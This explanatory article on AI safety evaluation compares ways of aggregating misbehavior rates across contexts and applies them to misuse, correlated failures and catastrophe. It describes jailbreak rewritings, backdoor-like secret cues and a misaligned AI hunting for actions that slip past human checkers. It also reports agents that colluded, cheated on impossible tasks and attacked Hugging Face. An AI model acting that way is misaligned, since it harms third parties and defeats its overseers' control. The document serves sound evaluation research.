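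The results also extend beyond harmful requests. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller, 0.14 against 0.18, on questions where no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice between two written answers may not match its behavior in open-ended work.

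#### The same distribution in test and in use

Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same pool, so the assumption that both come from the same distribution held in these experiments. In real use, the two distributions can diverge. To account for this, a developer can test on recent traffic or update the forecast during deployment.

The tests also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, where a direct test is impractical, but there is no direct evidence for this. In a related experiment on choosing between two query-writing models, the forecasts tended to be somewhat too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

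### Forecasting from the observed values alone

Angell and colleagues forecast the worst unseen query without fitting a line. Let F(τ) be the share of test queries with p(c) at or below a threshold τ. If n new queries come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is

1 − F(τ)^n

Angell and colleagues applied this method to their 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests. They used a random 30 percent to predict the rest, and the predictions closely matched the results. Importance sampling made this possible because it estimates the probability of any harmful response, not just of one fixed sentence. They suggest that such estimates could also improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

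However, this test is easier than predicting behavior on new requests. Because each request has 25 paraphrases and the split is random, nearly every request has paraphrases in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict the worst new wording of a familiar request. Splitting the data by request would show whether it can do the same for new requests.

Without extrapolation, the method also can't predict values higher than any in the test set. If none of about 2,300 test queries exceeds the threshold, the formula gives a zero chance that any new query will, no matter how many are run. Yet by the 3/n limit, up to 0.13 percent of queries could exceed it. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 5,400 new queries exceeds it would be 99.9 percent.

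### Searching for rare contexts

An evaluator can also apply importance sampling to the contexts, by drawing more of the ones likely to cause the behavior and then reweighting. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this with other methods in a deliberately simple setting. They used language models with one, two or four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and estimated how often a random context would make a given token the model's most probable next one. Because each context has only one possible reply in this setting, that frequency is the mean rate.

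The target tokens' true frequencies ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as running the model 65,000 times, which is too little for ordinary sampling to find most of these events. Wu and Hilton tried two versions of importance sampling. They also tried activation extrapolation, which records the model's internal activity in ordinary contexts, fits a distribution to it and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

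Activation extrapolation may still be useful when nobody can find a bad context. ARC, the research group behind the study, gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backward from an output to an input. Finding a context that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating that hash's probability is easy if one treats the outputs as random. A model that misbehaves only after a secret cue poses a similar difficulty, because importance sampling has to find the cue before it can give an estimate above zero.

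The most successful extrapolation method in the study treated two parts of the model's internal activity as independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that this assumption can fail, mostly in ways that make rare events look more common than they are. The paper also proposes a different way to score estimates, because methods can differ in whether they miss real failures or raise false alarms.

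These experiments are still far from tests of misalignment. As ARC acknowledges, the contexts consisted of tokens drawn independently of one another, and the "misbehavior" was a single token, which a developer could block.

#### Climbing through levels of severity

Eshra and colleagues developed a method called RARETRAP that needs only a model's replies. It divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For three levels of severity, each including the next, the probability of the most severe is

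P(level 3) = P(level 1) · P(level 2, given level 1) · P(level 3, given level 2)

If each of the three factors is 0.1, the event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the evaluator only has to measure events that occur one time in ten.

To find very long responses, Eshra and colleagues start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest responses. They make small random changes to the numbers behind these prompts, and accept a new prompt only if its response is at least as long as the shortest of the 100 responses. This gives them a new set of 1,000 prompts, and they repeat the process until they reach the target length.

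For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, about a third of the prompts produced responses of at least 20,000 tokens after three such selections. The estimated probability of a response that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate required 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling would produce only about one response that long, on average, in the same number.

Eshra and colleagues also report results from as few as 200 responses, but only for models that showed the behavior on at least a tenth of the prompts. Ordinary sampling was enough for those models. Less common cases took 1,900 to 3,700 responses. In four comparisons, the average of five runs agreed with ordinary sampling, but they do not claim accuracy for much rarer events.

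RARETRAP has so far measured only overlong and repetitive responses, which waste computing power but are not signs of misalignment. Applying it to deception or sabotage would require a graded measure of severity, because a yes-or-no judge provides no intermediate levels. It would also work better if small changes to prompts that elicit mild misbehavior could produce prompts that elicit severe misbehavior. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains an exact cue, such changes may not find the cue.

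### Deciding where to spend the next sample

An evaluator with a fixed set of prompts can use fewer samples by choosing each new prompt based on the results so far. Kher and colleagues do this with Bayesian statistics. They describe their knowledge of each prompt's probability of a bad response with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If the curve starts with parameters α and β, then r bad responses among n change them to α + r and β + n − r. With a flat starting curve (α = β = 1) and 100 clean responses, p(c) is below 2.9 percent with 95 percent probability, almost the same as the 3/n limit.

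After each response, one method calculates which prompt would most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts lie above a chosen threshold. It therefore samples doubtful prompts more than those clearly above or below the threshold. On two sets of agent tasks, household chores in a simulated home and questions that require web searches, this took 43 to 44 percent fewer responses than sampling all prompts equally.

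The number of samples saved depends on the threshold. Kher and colleagues also tested how often GPT-4o mini refuses 100 harmful prompts. They saved no samples when counting prompts with a refusal rate above 95 percent, because most prompts were close enough to that level to need many samples. With thresholds of 80 percent or lower, they saved 54 to 84 percent. A safety evaluation that looks for very small failure rates is more like the 95 percent case. Jones and colleagues' method could benefit more from choosing prompts this way, because it uses only the ten highest values. They suggest that an evaluator stop sampling any query that is unlikely to be among them.

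Kher and colleagues use the same curves to estimate the worst p(c) in the set. They estimate a 90 percent probability that GPT-4o mini refuses at least one of the 100 harmful prompts less than 2 percent of the time. Such estimates can depend heavily on the starting curves when there are few responses per prompt. Suppose 100 prompts each get ten clean responses. With flat, independent starting curves, the worst p(c) has an even chance of being above 36 percent. The standard confidence limit for the same data is 26 percent. The Bayesian figure is higher because using flat, independent curves for 100 prompts amounts to assuming, before any test, that the worst p(c) is probably above 99 percent.

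## How the choice of rule changes the verdict on one model

Even an evaluator who knew p(c) exactly for every context would have to choose a rule. When each request has several wordings, the evaluator has to choose both how to combine the results for different wordings of one request and how to combine the results across requests.

### Rules within requests and across them

Let p(r, v) again be the probability of misbehavior on wording v of request r, and suppose that all requests and wordings are equally common. Using either the mean or the maximum at each step gives four numbers.

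| Within each request | Across requests | Whose rate of misbehavior this is |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | People who make a random request in a random wording |
| Maximum | Mean | People who make a random request in its most dangerous wording |
| Mean | Maximum | Someone who makes the worst request in a random wording |
| Maximum | Maximum | Someone who uses the most dangerous wording of all |

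The mean of means is the ordinary mean rate M, and the maximum of maximums is the worst-context value W. The mean, over requests, of the misbehavior probability under each request's worst wording lies between M and W. It is also at most M times the number of wordings per request, because the largest of a request's probabilities is at most their sum. With 25 wordings, it equals M if wording makes no difference, and 25 times M if all of each request's misbehavior comes from a single wording.

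### One model, six results

Suppose an evaluator has 100 requests with 25 wordings each. The model misbehaves with probability 0.1 on one wording of each of 20 requests, and never misbehaves on the other 2,480 wordings. The table shows this model's result under six rules and compares each result with three possible limits.

| Rule | Result | Limit 0.0005 | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
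| Mean of means | 0.0008 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Highest mean of any request | 0.004 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mean of worst wordings | 0.02 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Overall maximum | 0.1 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 99th percentile | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.1 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The mean is 20 × 0.1 / 2,500, or 0.0008, and the mean of the worst wordings is 20 × 0.1 / 100, or 0.02. The 20 bad wordings make up 0.8 percent of all contexts, so the 99th percentile is 0 and the 99.5th is 0.1. At a limit of 0.01, the model passes under three rules and fails under three. The tail average depends less on the chosen level than the percentile does. It is 0.08 over the worst 1 percent of contexts and 0.1 over the worst 0.5 percent.

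The results also depend on which requests the bad wordings belong to. If all 20 belonged to one request, the mean, the maximum and both percentiles would stay the same, since they treat the 2,500 contexts as a single pool. But the mean of each request's worst wording would fall from 0.02 to 0.001, and the highest mean of any request would rise from 0.004 to 0.08. With a limit of 0.01, the model would now pass on the first of these two measures and fail on the second, instead of the other way round.

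Many benchmarks use only one wording per request. If the evaluator picks each wording at random, the chance of missing all 20 bad ones is (24/25)^20, or 44 percent. With a limit of 0.05 on the maximum, the model would then pass 44 percent of the time, even if the evaluator measured every tested p(c) exactly. Two evaluators who picked their wordings independently would reach opposite verdicts about half the time.

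With only one response per request, the chance of seeing no misbehavior rises to 92 percent. Testing each of the 2,500 wordings once lowers that chance to 12 percent and gives a fair estimate of the mean, but one bad response is not enough to tell whether that wording's p(c) is 0.1 or 0.001. With 30 responses per wording, or 75,000 in total, each bad wording would have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one bad response.

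### Separate limits for separate rules

The verdicts in the table differ partly because every rule uses the same limit. An evaluator would normally set a higher limit for the maximum than for the mean, for example 0.05 versus 0.001.

The rules can disagree even with separate limits. With these limits, the model in the example passes on the mean and fails on the maximum, while a model that misbehaves with probability 0.002 in every context fails on the mean and passes on the maximum. Both kinds of disagreement are possible whenever the limit on the maximum is higher than the limit on the mean. If the two limits are equal, any model that passes on the maximum also passes on the mean, but another model can still pass on the mean and fail on the maximum.

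### Repeated sampling and the order of two models

The ranking of real models can also change with the rule. In the repeated-sampling test by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when judged on a single greedy reply, but after 10,000 samples Llama had answered 74.0 percent of the requests harmfully and Qwen 63.9 percent.

According to the paper, "Llama-3.2-8B" answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen until 1,000 samples per request, but no model by that name was tested. This must mean Llama-3.1-8B, since the only Llama 3.2 model tested was much smaller and answered 16.6 percent of requests harmfully with a single greedy reply. In the team's separate test with 100 samples per request, 11 percent of requests drew a harmful reply from Llama and 17 percent from Qwen, which fits this reading. That test covered only 100 requests, so the difference could be due to chance.

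Apart from the tie, the five models ranked in the same order with one greedy reply as after 10,000 samples. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest share of requests with a harmful reply, followed by Phi-4, Qwen, Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Llama. In these data, therefore, only models with similar shares changed places.

The share of requests with at least one bad reply in K samples is itself an aggregation rule. Its expected value is the average over requests of

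1 − (1 − p)^K

With K = 1, this is the mean rate. As K grows, it approaches the share of requests that have any chance of misbehavior. Suppose model D misbehaves with probability 0.05 on 10 percent of requests, and model E with probability 0.001 on 60 percent.

| Samples per request | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 60% |

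Model E looks far worse than Model D after 10,000 samples, although its mean rate and worst-context value are both lower. Similarly, Llama's higher share at 10,000 samples is not evidence that it misbehaves more often than Qwen in ordinary use.

### How judge errors widen the gap

Counting requests with at least one bad reply also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies, the mean rate rises by about one percentage point, but a request with 100 harmless replies has a 63 percent chance of being counted as having a bad one.

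*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example with 50 harmful requests, each sent 100 times unchanged. All 50 succeeded at least once under a keyword rule, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The share of requests that succeeded at least once was 80 and 50 percent under two other automated judges, and about 42 percent when people judged the replies. An evaluator who used the keyword rule would greatly overestimate how much misbehavior repeated sampling reveals.

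Judge errors probably don't account for most of the result for Llama. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 refusals from every model, at least 63 percent of each model's requests would have had a reply flagged as harmful after 10,000 samples. Olmo's share was 17.9 percent, so the judge's error rate on its replies must have been much lower. The judge could still make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's.

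### Ties at zero and at 100 percent

A rule can also hide differences between models by giving them all the lowest or highest possible score. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) tested four models on 100 harmful requests. With one greedy reply to each original request, all four scored 0 percent. The test then applied 18 fixed rewritings meant to get past safeguards, and three models scored 100 percent. The paper also scored the models on how much harmful behavior was reachable, rather than on whether an attack succeeded. Among those three, Mistral-7B scored 0.782 and the two Qwen2.5 models scored about 0.91 each, where lower is better.

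Models can also tie when a test draws only a few replies. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, compared four models. They scored similarly with three replies per prompt at temperature 0, but their failure rates differed substantially with 20 to 100 replies at several temperatures.

The number of replies alone can't explain a systematic shift in a mean rate, because using 3 replies instead of 100 makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Broadwater's two tests also differed in temperature and scoring. Another paper on the same method, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), counts every reply, including gibberish, as a failure unless it is labeled safe and coherent. Some of the differences may therefore come from incoherent replies rather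 than unsafe ones.

Larsen estimates that judging each request by a single reply misclassifies 7.6 percent of requests, and warns that evaluators using different random seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is a serious problem for verdicts on individual requests but a smaller one for the mean. A typical run would misclassify about 67 of Larsen's 876 requests. If these errors are independent, many cancel out, and the overall compliance rate typically shifts by less than one percentage point. That would change a verdict on the mean only if the model were already close to the limit.

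### Rankings that survive a change of rule

Changing the rule does not always change how models rank. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts images and text, on racially stereotyped answers to questions about photographs of faces. They made several versions, varying how many parameters the training could adjust, and tested them on 250 ordinary questions about images and 150 text-only prompts unrelated to the training.

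Each model gave three answers per question, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100. The main results use the highest of the three scores, averaged over all questions. For one version, this worst-of-three score on the image questions was 70.71, while the mean of all three scores was 55.23. With both methods, misalignment scores rose with the number of adjustable parameters and then leveled off, and they were higher for image questions than for text-only prompts at every training setting.

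This is good evidence that the worst-of-three rule did not create these trends. It is weaker evidence that the rules agree in general, because all the models came from one base model and the same training data. The three answers were also sampled from the same context, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of wording. If the scores for each question vary by a similar amount in every model, taking the highest of three raises every model's score by about the same amount, and the order stays the same. With a pass mark of 60, the rules would still have given opposite verdicts on the version with scores of 70.71 and 55.23.

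Rankings also stayed partly stable when evaluators changed how they combined judges' votes. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a test of risks specific to Korean culture, scored 12 models using two judges. On one set of prompts, the average attack success rate was 30.9 percent when either judge's vote was enough to count an attack as successful, and 13.8 percent when both had to agree. The most and least vulnerable models were the same under all four ways of combining or choosing the judges. But if the average had to stay below 20 percent, requiring both judges to agree would change the result from a fail to a pass.

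Models with similar scores swap ranks more easily. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 versions of the instructions to the judge. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. The safest and least safe models almost never changed rank, while some pairs in the middle did. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found larger changes among small models when many replies received an ambiguous score of 0.5 and the evaluator had to decide how to count them. On a test with few ambiguous replies, the rankings were fairly stable.

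### Best and average wordings in tests of ability

Research on ability shows more clearly how rankings depend on the way evaluators combine scores from different wordings. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested early open models with hundreds of paraphrased instructions. For each model and task, they calculated accuracy on the best-scoring instruction and average accuracy across all instructions.

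On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first when each used its best instruction, with an accuracy of 0.74. Their averages across instructions were 0.17 and 0.15. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the 0.74, but with 100 examples per instruction, noise can't explain most of a gap this large. Across one benchmark, models built on LLaMA matched those built on T5 when each used its best instruction, but tended to have lower averages because they failed almost completely on many paraphrases.

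Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the purpose of a test should determine the measure. A company that builds one application can choose the best instruction and keep it, while the developer of a general model should report the average. In a safety test, a company with a fixed system prompt would similarly choose the prompt with the lowest rate of misbehavior, but it would still need to test that prompt with many user messages.

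They also checked whether faulty paraphrases caused the results. People judged about 10 to 16 percent of the automatic paraphrases incorrect, but removing these hardly changed the rankings on either measure, apart from one task with an apparent scoring error. Rankings in a safety test could be more sensitive to faulty paraphrases, since a rewrite that softens a harmful request may change whether the model should refuse it.

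### When the rules must agree

The rules must give the same verdict if p(c) is nearly constant and not close to the limit. Suppose p(c) lies between 0.002 and 0.003 in every context. The mean, the maximum, every quantile and every two-step combination then lie in the same range, so the model passes under every rule if the limit is 0.003 or higher and fails under every rule if the limit is below 0.002.

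The rules also can't rank one model as worse than another if its p(c) is equal or lower in every context. This holds for any weights and at either step, though some rules may produce a tie. A filter that only replaces bad replies with refusals can't raise p(c) in any context, so no rule can rank the filtered model as worse than the original. Two separately trained models are less likely to meet this condition, because the worst wording often differs between models, as Cao and colleagues found.

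A weaker condition is enough for rules that pool all contexts. If the first model's share of contexts above each level of p(c) is no larger than the second's, then its mean, maximum, quantiles and tail averages are no higher either. The contexts above a given level can differ between the two models. The condition is not enough for two-step rules. In the earlier example, moving 20 bad wordings into one request leaves every such share unchanged but reduces the mean of the requests' worst wordings from 0.02 to 0.001.

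The rules can give different verdicts when a model is better in most contexts and much worse in a few. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites question-answering experiments in which irrelevant context improved some answers and worsened others. These changes largely canceled out in mean accuracy, but results on the worst-affected questions were substantially worse. A safety update could have a similar effect. If it lowers p(c) from 0.01 to 0.005 in 99 of 100 contexts and raises it from 0.01 to 0.505 in the last one, the mean stays at 0.01 but the maximum rises to 0.505.

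The mean also limits how high the tail average can be, so an evaluator can set the limit on the mean low enough to guarantee that a model passes the tail-average test at a chosen quantile. But even a model with a mean of 0.0001 could still misbehave every time in one context out of 10,000.

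## Which rule fits misuse, spontaneous misalignment and catastrophe

A model that always misbehaves in one context out of 10,000 might only annoy a few users or might be very dangerous, depending on the threat model. To choose a rule, an evaluator can ask who selects the contexts, whether failures are independent, and how the harm grows with the number of failures.

### Three questions about the danger

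In ordinary use, nobody selects contexts for their effect on the model, so the number of failures depends on how common the bad contexts are. An attacker looks for bad contexts, so a rare one can matter as much as a common one if the attacker can find it.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a 2021 post about when to assume the worst case, gives an example of each case. In one, ten people check the actions that a misaligned AI proposes. Very few possible actions may be both disastrous and able to get past the checkers, but the AI is searching for them, so their rarity gives little protection. In the other, training might produce a model that passes every test and then causes a disaster. Training doesn't search for such models, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models it could produce.

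The independence of failures determines whether they come one at a time or in batches. This matters when harm isn't proportional to the number of failures. A hundred rude replies are roughly a hundred times as bad as one. But a hundred trading programs that all sell at once can do far more than a hundred times the damage of one, and some mistakes are so bad that a second would add little harm.

| Danger | Who selects the contexts | How harm grows | Suitable measure |
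|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous misalignment with reparable harm | Nobody | In proportion to the number of failures | Mean rate over real use |
| Misuse | An attacker | With the number of successes the attacker needs | Best result within a search budget |
| Many copies failing together | Nobody, but the copies share a context | Sharply, above a certain number of failures | Share of contexts with p(c) above a certain level |
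| One irreversible failure | Nobody, an attacker or the model itself | One failure is enough | Mean rate with a very low limit, or an upper bound on the worst-context value |

### Small harms that people can repair

Suppose a company's AI office assistant sometimes invents a figure in a summary, and each invention costs $20 to find and correct. With a mean rate of 0.0005 and a million summaries a year, the expected annual cost is 1,000,000 × 0.0005 × $20, or $10,000. Knowing that p(c) reaches 0.9 in some context would not help the company estimate this cost.

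The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made a more general argument for judging a model by its average behavior in such cases. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. Only its average behavior matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. Developers then don't have to anticipate strange contexts. If people start using the model differently, it may do badly for a while, but the developer can retrain it on the new contexts before much harm accumulates.

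He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make, k the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from an earlier one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the model's total shortfall, compared with an aligned model, to grow no faster than

ρ · k · √T

The average shortfall per decision then shrinks in proportion to ρ · k/√T. Suppose the limit on the total shortfall is exactly ρ · k · √T, with ρ = $1 and k = 1,000. After a million decisions, the limit averages $1 per decision, which guarantees nothing because no decision can lose more than $1. After 100 million decisions, it averages 10 cents. If one decision could lose $1 million, the limit would still average $100,000 per decision after 100 million decisions.

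Mathematicians have proved limits like this for simpler learning problems but not for neural networks. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly, and says the experiments he knows of broadly match the theory.

Whether a situation is low-stakes depends mostly on the model's surroundings. The stakes can be low when a model drafts emails that a person reads before sending, and high when the same model controls a payment system. An evaluator therefore can't choose the rule by looking at the model alone.

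One objection to the mean is that it treats ten failures for one customer the same as one failure for each of ten customers. A company whose messages all fall in model B's bad contexts would find the model useless, even though the overall mean is 0.00045. The evaluator can calculate a separate mean for each customer or type of use, which still uses the mean but changes the weights.

Another objection is that repairs take time. If a service sends a million replies a day with a mean misbehavior rate of 0.0005, and its developer needs two weeks to notice a problem and retrain the model, users will receive about 7,000 bad replies in the meantime. The mean is still the right measure if 7,000 bad replies are tolerable. If they aren't, the developer has to lower the rate or shorten the delay.

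The most serious difficulty is harm that people can't recognize. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could still make this world much worse if people didn't understand what each step did. Retraining wouldn't help, because the people rating the model's decisions would approve of the harmful ones. The measured mean would also be too low, since it only includes failures that the judge detects. Having experts examine a small random sample of decisions more thoroughly would help with failures that are merely hard to notice. But if even the experts can't recognize a failure, switching to another rule won't help, because every rule uses the same labels.

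### What an attacker can find

People who misuse a model differ in how hard they try. Some type a harmful request once and give up if the model refuses, and the mean rate of misbehavior over harmful requests predicts how often they succeed. Jones and colleagues study a more persistent type, the non-adaptive adversary, who sends many queries without learning from the replies. For n such queries, the tail quantile at 1/n is a natural measure. The most determined attackers revise each attempt based on the result of the last one. For these attackers, an evaluator needs to know the best result they can get by searching within their budget.

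Suppose an attacker who knows nothing about the model tries 1,000 of the 10,000 contexts in the earlier example. Each of model B's five bad contexts has a 90 percent chance of being left out, so the attacker has about a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of trying at least one. The table assumes one response per context. Its last two columns assume that the attacker keeps using a bad context after finding one.

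| | Chance of a bad response in the first 1,000 tries | Average tries per further success | Average tries for 100 further successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86% | 500 | 50,000 |
| Model B | 38% | 1.1 | 111 |
| Model C | 39% | 20 | 2,000 |

An attacker who needs one bad response, such as a single piece of dangerous information, has the best chance against model A. An attacker who needs a different fraudulent message for each of 100 victims would do much better against model B, after finding one of its bad contexts. The "best result" therefore depends on the attacker's purpose. If one success is enough, the evaluator should report the chance of at least one success within the budget, but if the attacker needs many, the highest p(c) the search finds is more informative.

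Limiting the number of tries also protects some models more than others. Suppose a service closes an account after 20 harmful requests, and the attacker already knows a bad context. The chance of at least one success before the account closes is 4 percent for model A, 64 percent for model C and nearly 100 percent for model B. Closing accounts is therefore a good defense for model A but almost useless for model B, unless the service also blocks the bad contexts.

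#### Objections to the search budget

Attackers may search more thoroughly than an evaluator, even if each has no more resources, because there may be many of them. If five attackers each try 1,000 random contexts, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one of them finds a bad context for model B. If that attacker publishes it, later attackers don't have to search. The relevant budget is then closer to the total effort of all attackers than to that of a typical one.

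ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests a partial answer by treating a red team, a group that tries to make a model fail, as a process that produces contexts with certain probabilities. An evaluator can then ask how likely the process is to produce a context in which the model behaves catastrophically, even if it has not yet produced one. If each campaign has a 1 percent chance of success, a single red-team campaign will probably fail, but 500 similar, independent campaigns by attackers have a 99 percent chance of at least one success.

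This is in effect a mean rate, with weights taken from the red team's search rather than from ordinary use. It depends on how closely the red team resembles the attackers, so the estimate can be far too low if attackers discover a method the red team never uses.

Another objection is that a successful attack may not achieve much. A model might reveal instructions that are already widely available, or produce a plan that doesn't work. The evaluator can address this by counting a response as misbehavior only if it gives the attacker a meaningful advantage. This requires a judge who knows the subject, and because fewer responses count as misbehavior, they are harder to find.

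### Copies that fail together

A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once. If they all receive the same document, news report or software update, they may face nearly the same context, so their failures are not independent.

If two copies each give one response in the same randomly chosen context, the correlation between their failures is

r = Var(p(c)) / (M · (1 − M))

A value of 0 means the two copies fail independently, and a value of 1 means they always fail together. For model A, p(c) never varies, so r is 0. The value is about 0.05 for model C and 0.90 for model B. A model's copies are therefore most likely to fail together if its misbehavior is concentrated in contexts where p(c) is high.

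Suppose 1,000 copies of a model meet the same context, and serious harm occurs only if the number that misbehave reaches some threshold. The table shows the chance of reaching each of three thresholds.

| Copies that must misbehave | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 | Practically 0 | 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 1 in 2,000 | Practically 0 |

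When harm requires at least 100 copies to misbehave, only model B is a practical danger. If the shared context is one of B's five bad contexts, about 900 copies will misbehave. In one of model C's bad contexts, about 50 copies misbehave, and the chance of 100 or more is less than one in a billion. With model A, two copies typically misbehave.

The 1 in 2,000 chance applies to each shared context, so if the copies meet a new one every day, model B has about a 17 percent chance of causing serious harm within a year.

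The right measure here is the share of contexts in which p(c) is high enough to produce the required m failures among n copies, which means above about m/n. This is the behavior frequency that Jones and colleagues define, with the threshold taken from the threat model. For 100 failures among 1,000 copies, m/n is 0.1, which model B exceeds in 1 of every 2,000 contexts and model C never exceeds. If 30 failures are enough, m/n falls to 0.03, and model C becomes more dangerous than model B.

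The table also shows that the choice depends heavily on how many copies have to fail before a power company loses control of its network, which an engineer might know only roughly. In that case, the evaluator can report the share of contexts where p(c) exceeds each of several thresholds, so the operator can see how much the answer depends on the threshold.

Giving each copy different instructions or using several models reduces the risk of harm that requires many simultaneous failures, but increases the risk when a single failure is enough. If every copy of model B had its own independent context, the chance of 100 failures among 1,000 copies would be practically zero, but the chance of at least one failure would rise from 0.05 percent to 36 percent. Different instructions also may not make failures independent, because copies can still share a weakness from training.

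#### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides evidence that copies of a model do not fail independently. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one research model.

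METR also looked at the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent of them joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. METR describes one agent that refused to participate.

Given these figures, the agents cannot each have failed independently at the average rate. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 700 participants were at most 3.5 percent of them. At that rate, about 19 of the 533 agents would have joined, but at least 480 did. An evaluator who knew only the average over all agents could not have predicted that nearly all of this group would join.

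The high participation rate alone doesn't establish that the agents influenced one another. If p(c) were 0.9 in a context they all shared, about 480 of 533 would have joined even if each had decided separately. But METR found that agents shared information and gave one another assignments, so influence probably played a part as well.

Agents' influence on one another can make tests of a single agent misleading. Suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance of misbehaving by itself and a 90 percent chance once it sees another agent misbehave. Testing agents in isolation would give a rate of 1 percent. In a group of 533 that can see one another's actions, at least one has a 99.5 percent chance of starting, and about 480 will probably then join in. Messages from other agents are part of the context, so an evaluator can measure this effect, but only if the test includes such messages.

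METR investigated this single incident because something had gone badly wrong, so we can't infer from it how often groups of agents behave this way. Many of the agents had also received tasks that turned out to be impossible, which gave them an unusual reason to look for ways to cheat. The exact counts are uncertain because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records and could check only some of their work. Even a fairly large error, though, would not bring the counts close to those expected under independence.

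### When one failure is too many

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes alignment, where the goal is good average performance, from high-stakes alignment, where one action can be catastrophic and the goal is to avoid worst-case failures. For high-stakes situations, they propose adversarial training, in which developers generate examples that make a model fail and train the model on them.

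Even when the stakes are high, the mean rate determines the chance of at least one failure if contexts arise independently and nobody selects them. The worst-context value therefore isn't automatically the right measure for high-stakes situations. Higher stakes do lower the acceptable mean rate. To keep the chance of any catastrophe in a billion uses below 1 percent, the mean rate has to be below about 1 in 100 billion. By the 3/n limit, confirming this with ordinary samples would take 300 billion clean responses.

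The mean rate could also change suddenly. Suppose a model always causes a catastrophe in a context that occurs in 1 in 100 billion uses. If a new product raises that to 1 in a million, the expected number of catastrophes in a billion uses rises from 0.01 to 1,000. An upper bound on the worst-context value would still hold. The practical argument for a worst-context rule is therefore that nobody can verify such a small mean or be sure it will stay the same.

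A low mean is also less reassuring if the model tends to fail where failure does the most harm. Researchers sometimes distinguish benign failures, in which a system handles an unfamiliar situation badly, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. A system with such a goal might behave well until misbehaving would help achieve it.

Suppose a failure does 1 million units of harm in 1 of every 100,000 contexts and 1 unit in all the others. One model fails at random with probability 0.00001 in every context. Another always fails in the high-harm contexts and never elsewhere. Both have a mean failure rate of 0.00001, but the second model's expected harm is about 90,000 times as high. Weighting each failure by its harm reveals the difference, provided the evaluator knows which contexts are dangerous and can test enough of them.

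### For and against assuming the worst

The clearest reason to use worst-case reasoning is that there is an adversary. Calling a proposed failure far-fetched is a good objection when contexts arise by chance, but a weak one when an attacker or a misaligned AI is looking for that failure. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* explains that the critic then has to argue that there is no such adversary, that no bad action exists, or that bad actions are too hard to find.

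Another reason is generality. The post compares alignment research with cryptography, where researchers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that protects messages under that assumption also works when fewer people are listening. Similarly, an agent that is safe whatever a web page contains is also safe with ordinary web pages, whereas a safeguard designed for average conditions may fail in worse ones.

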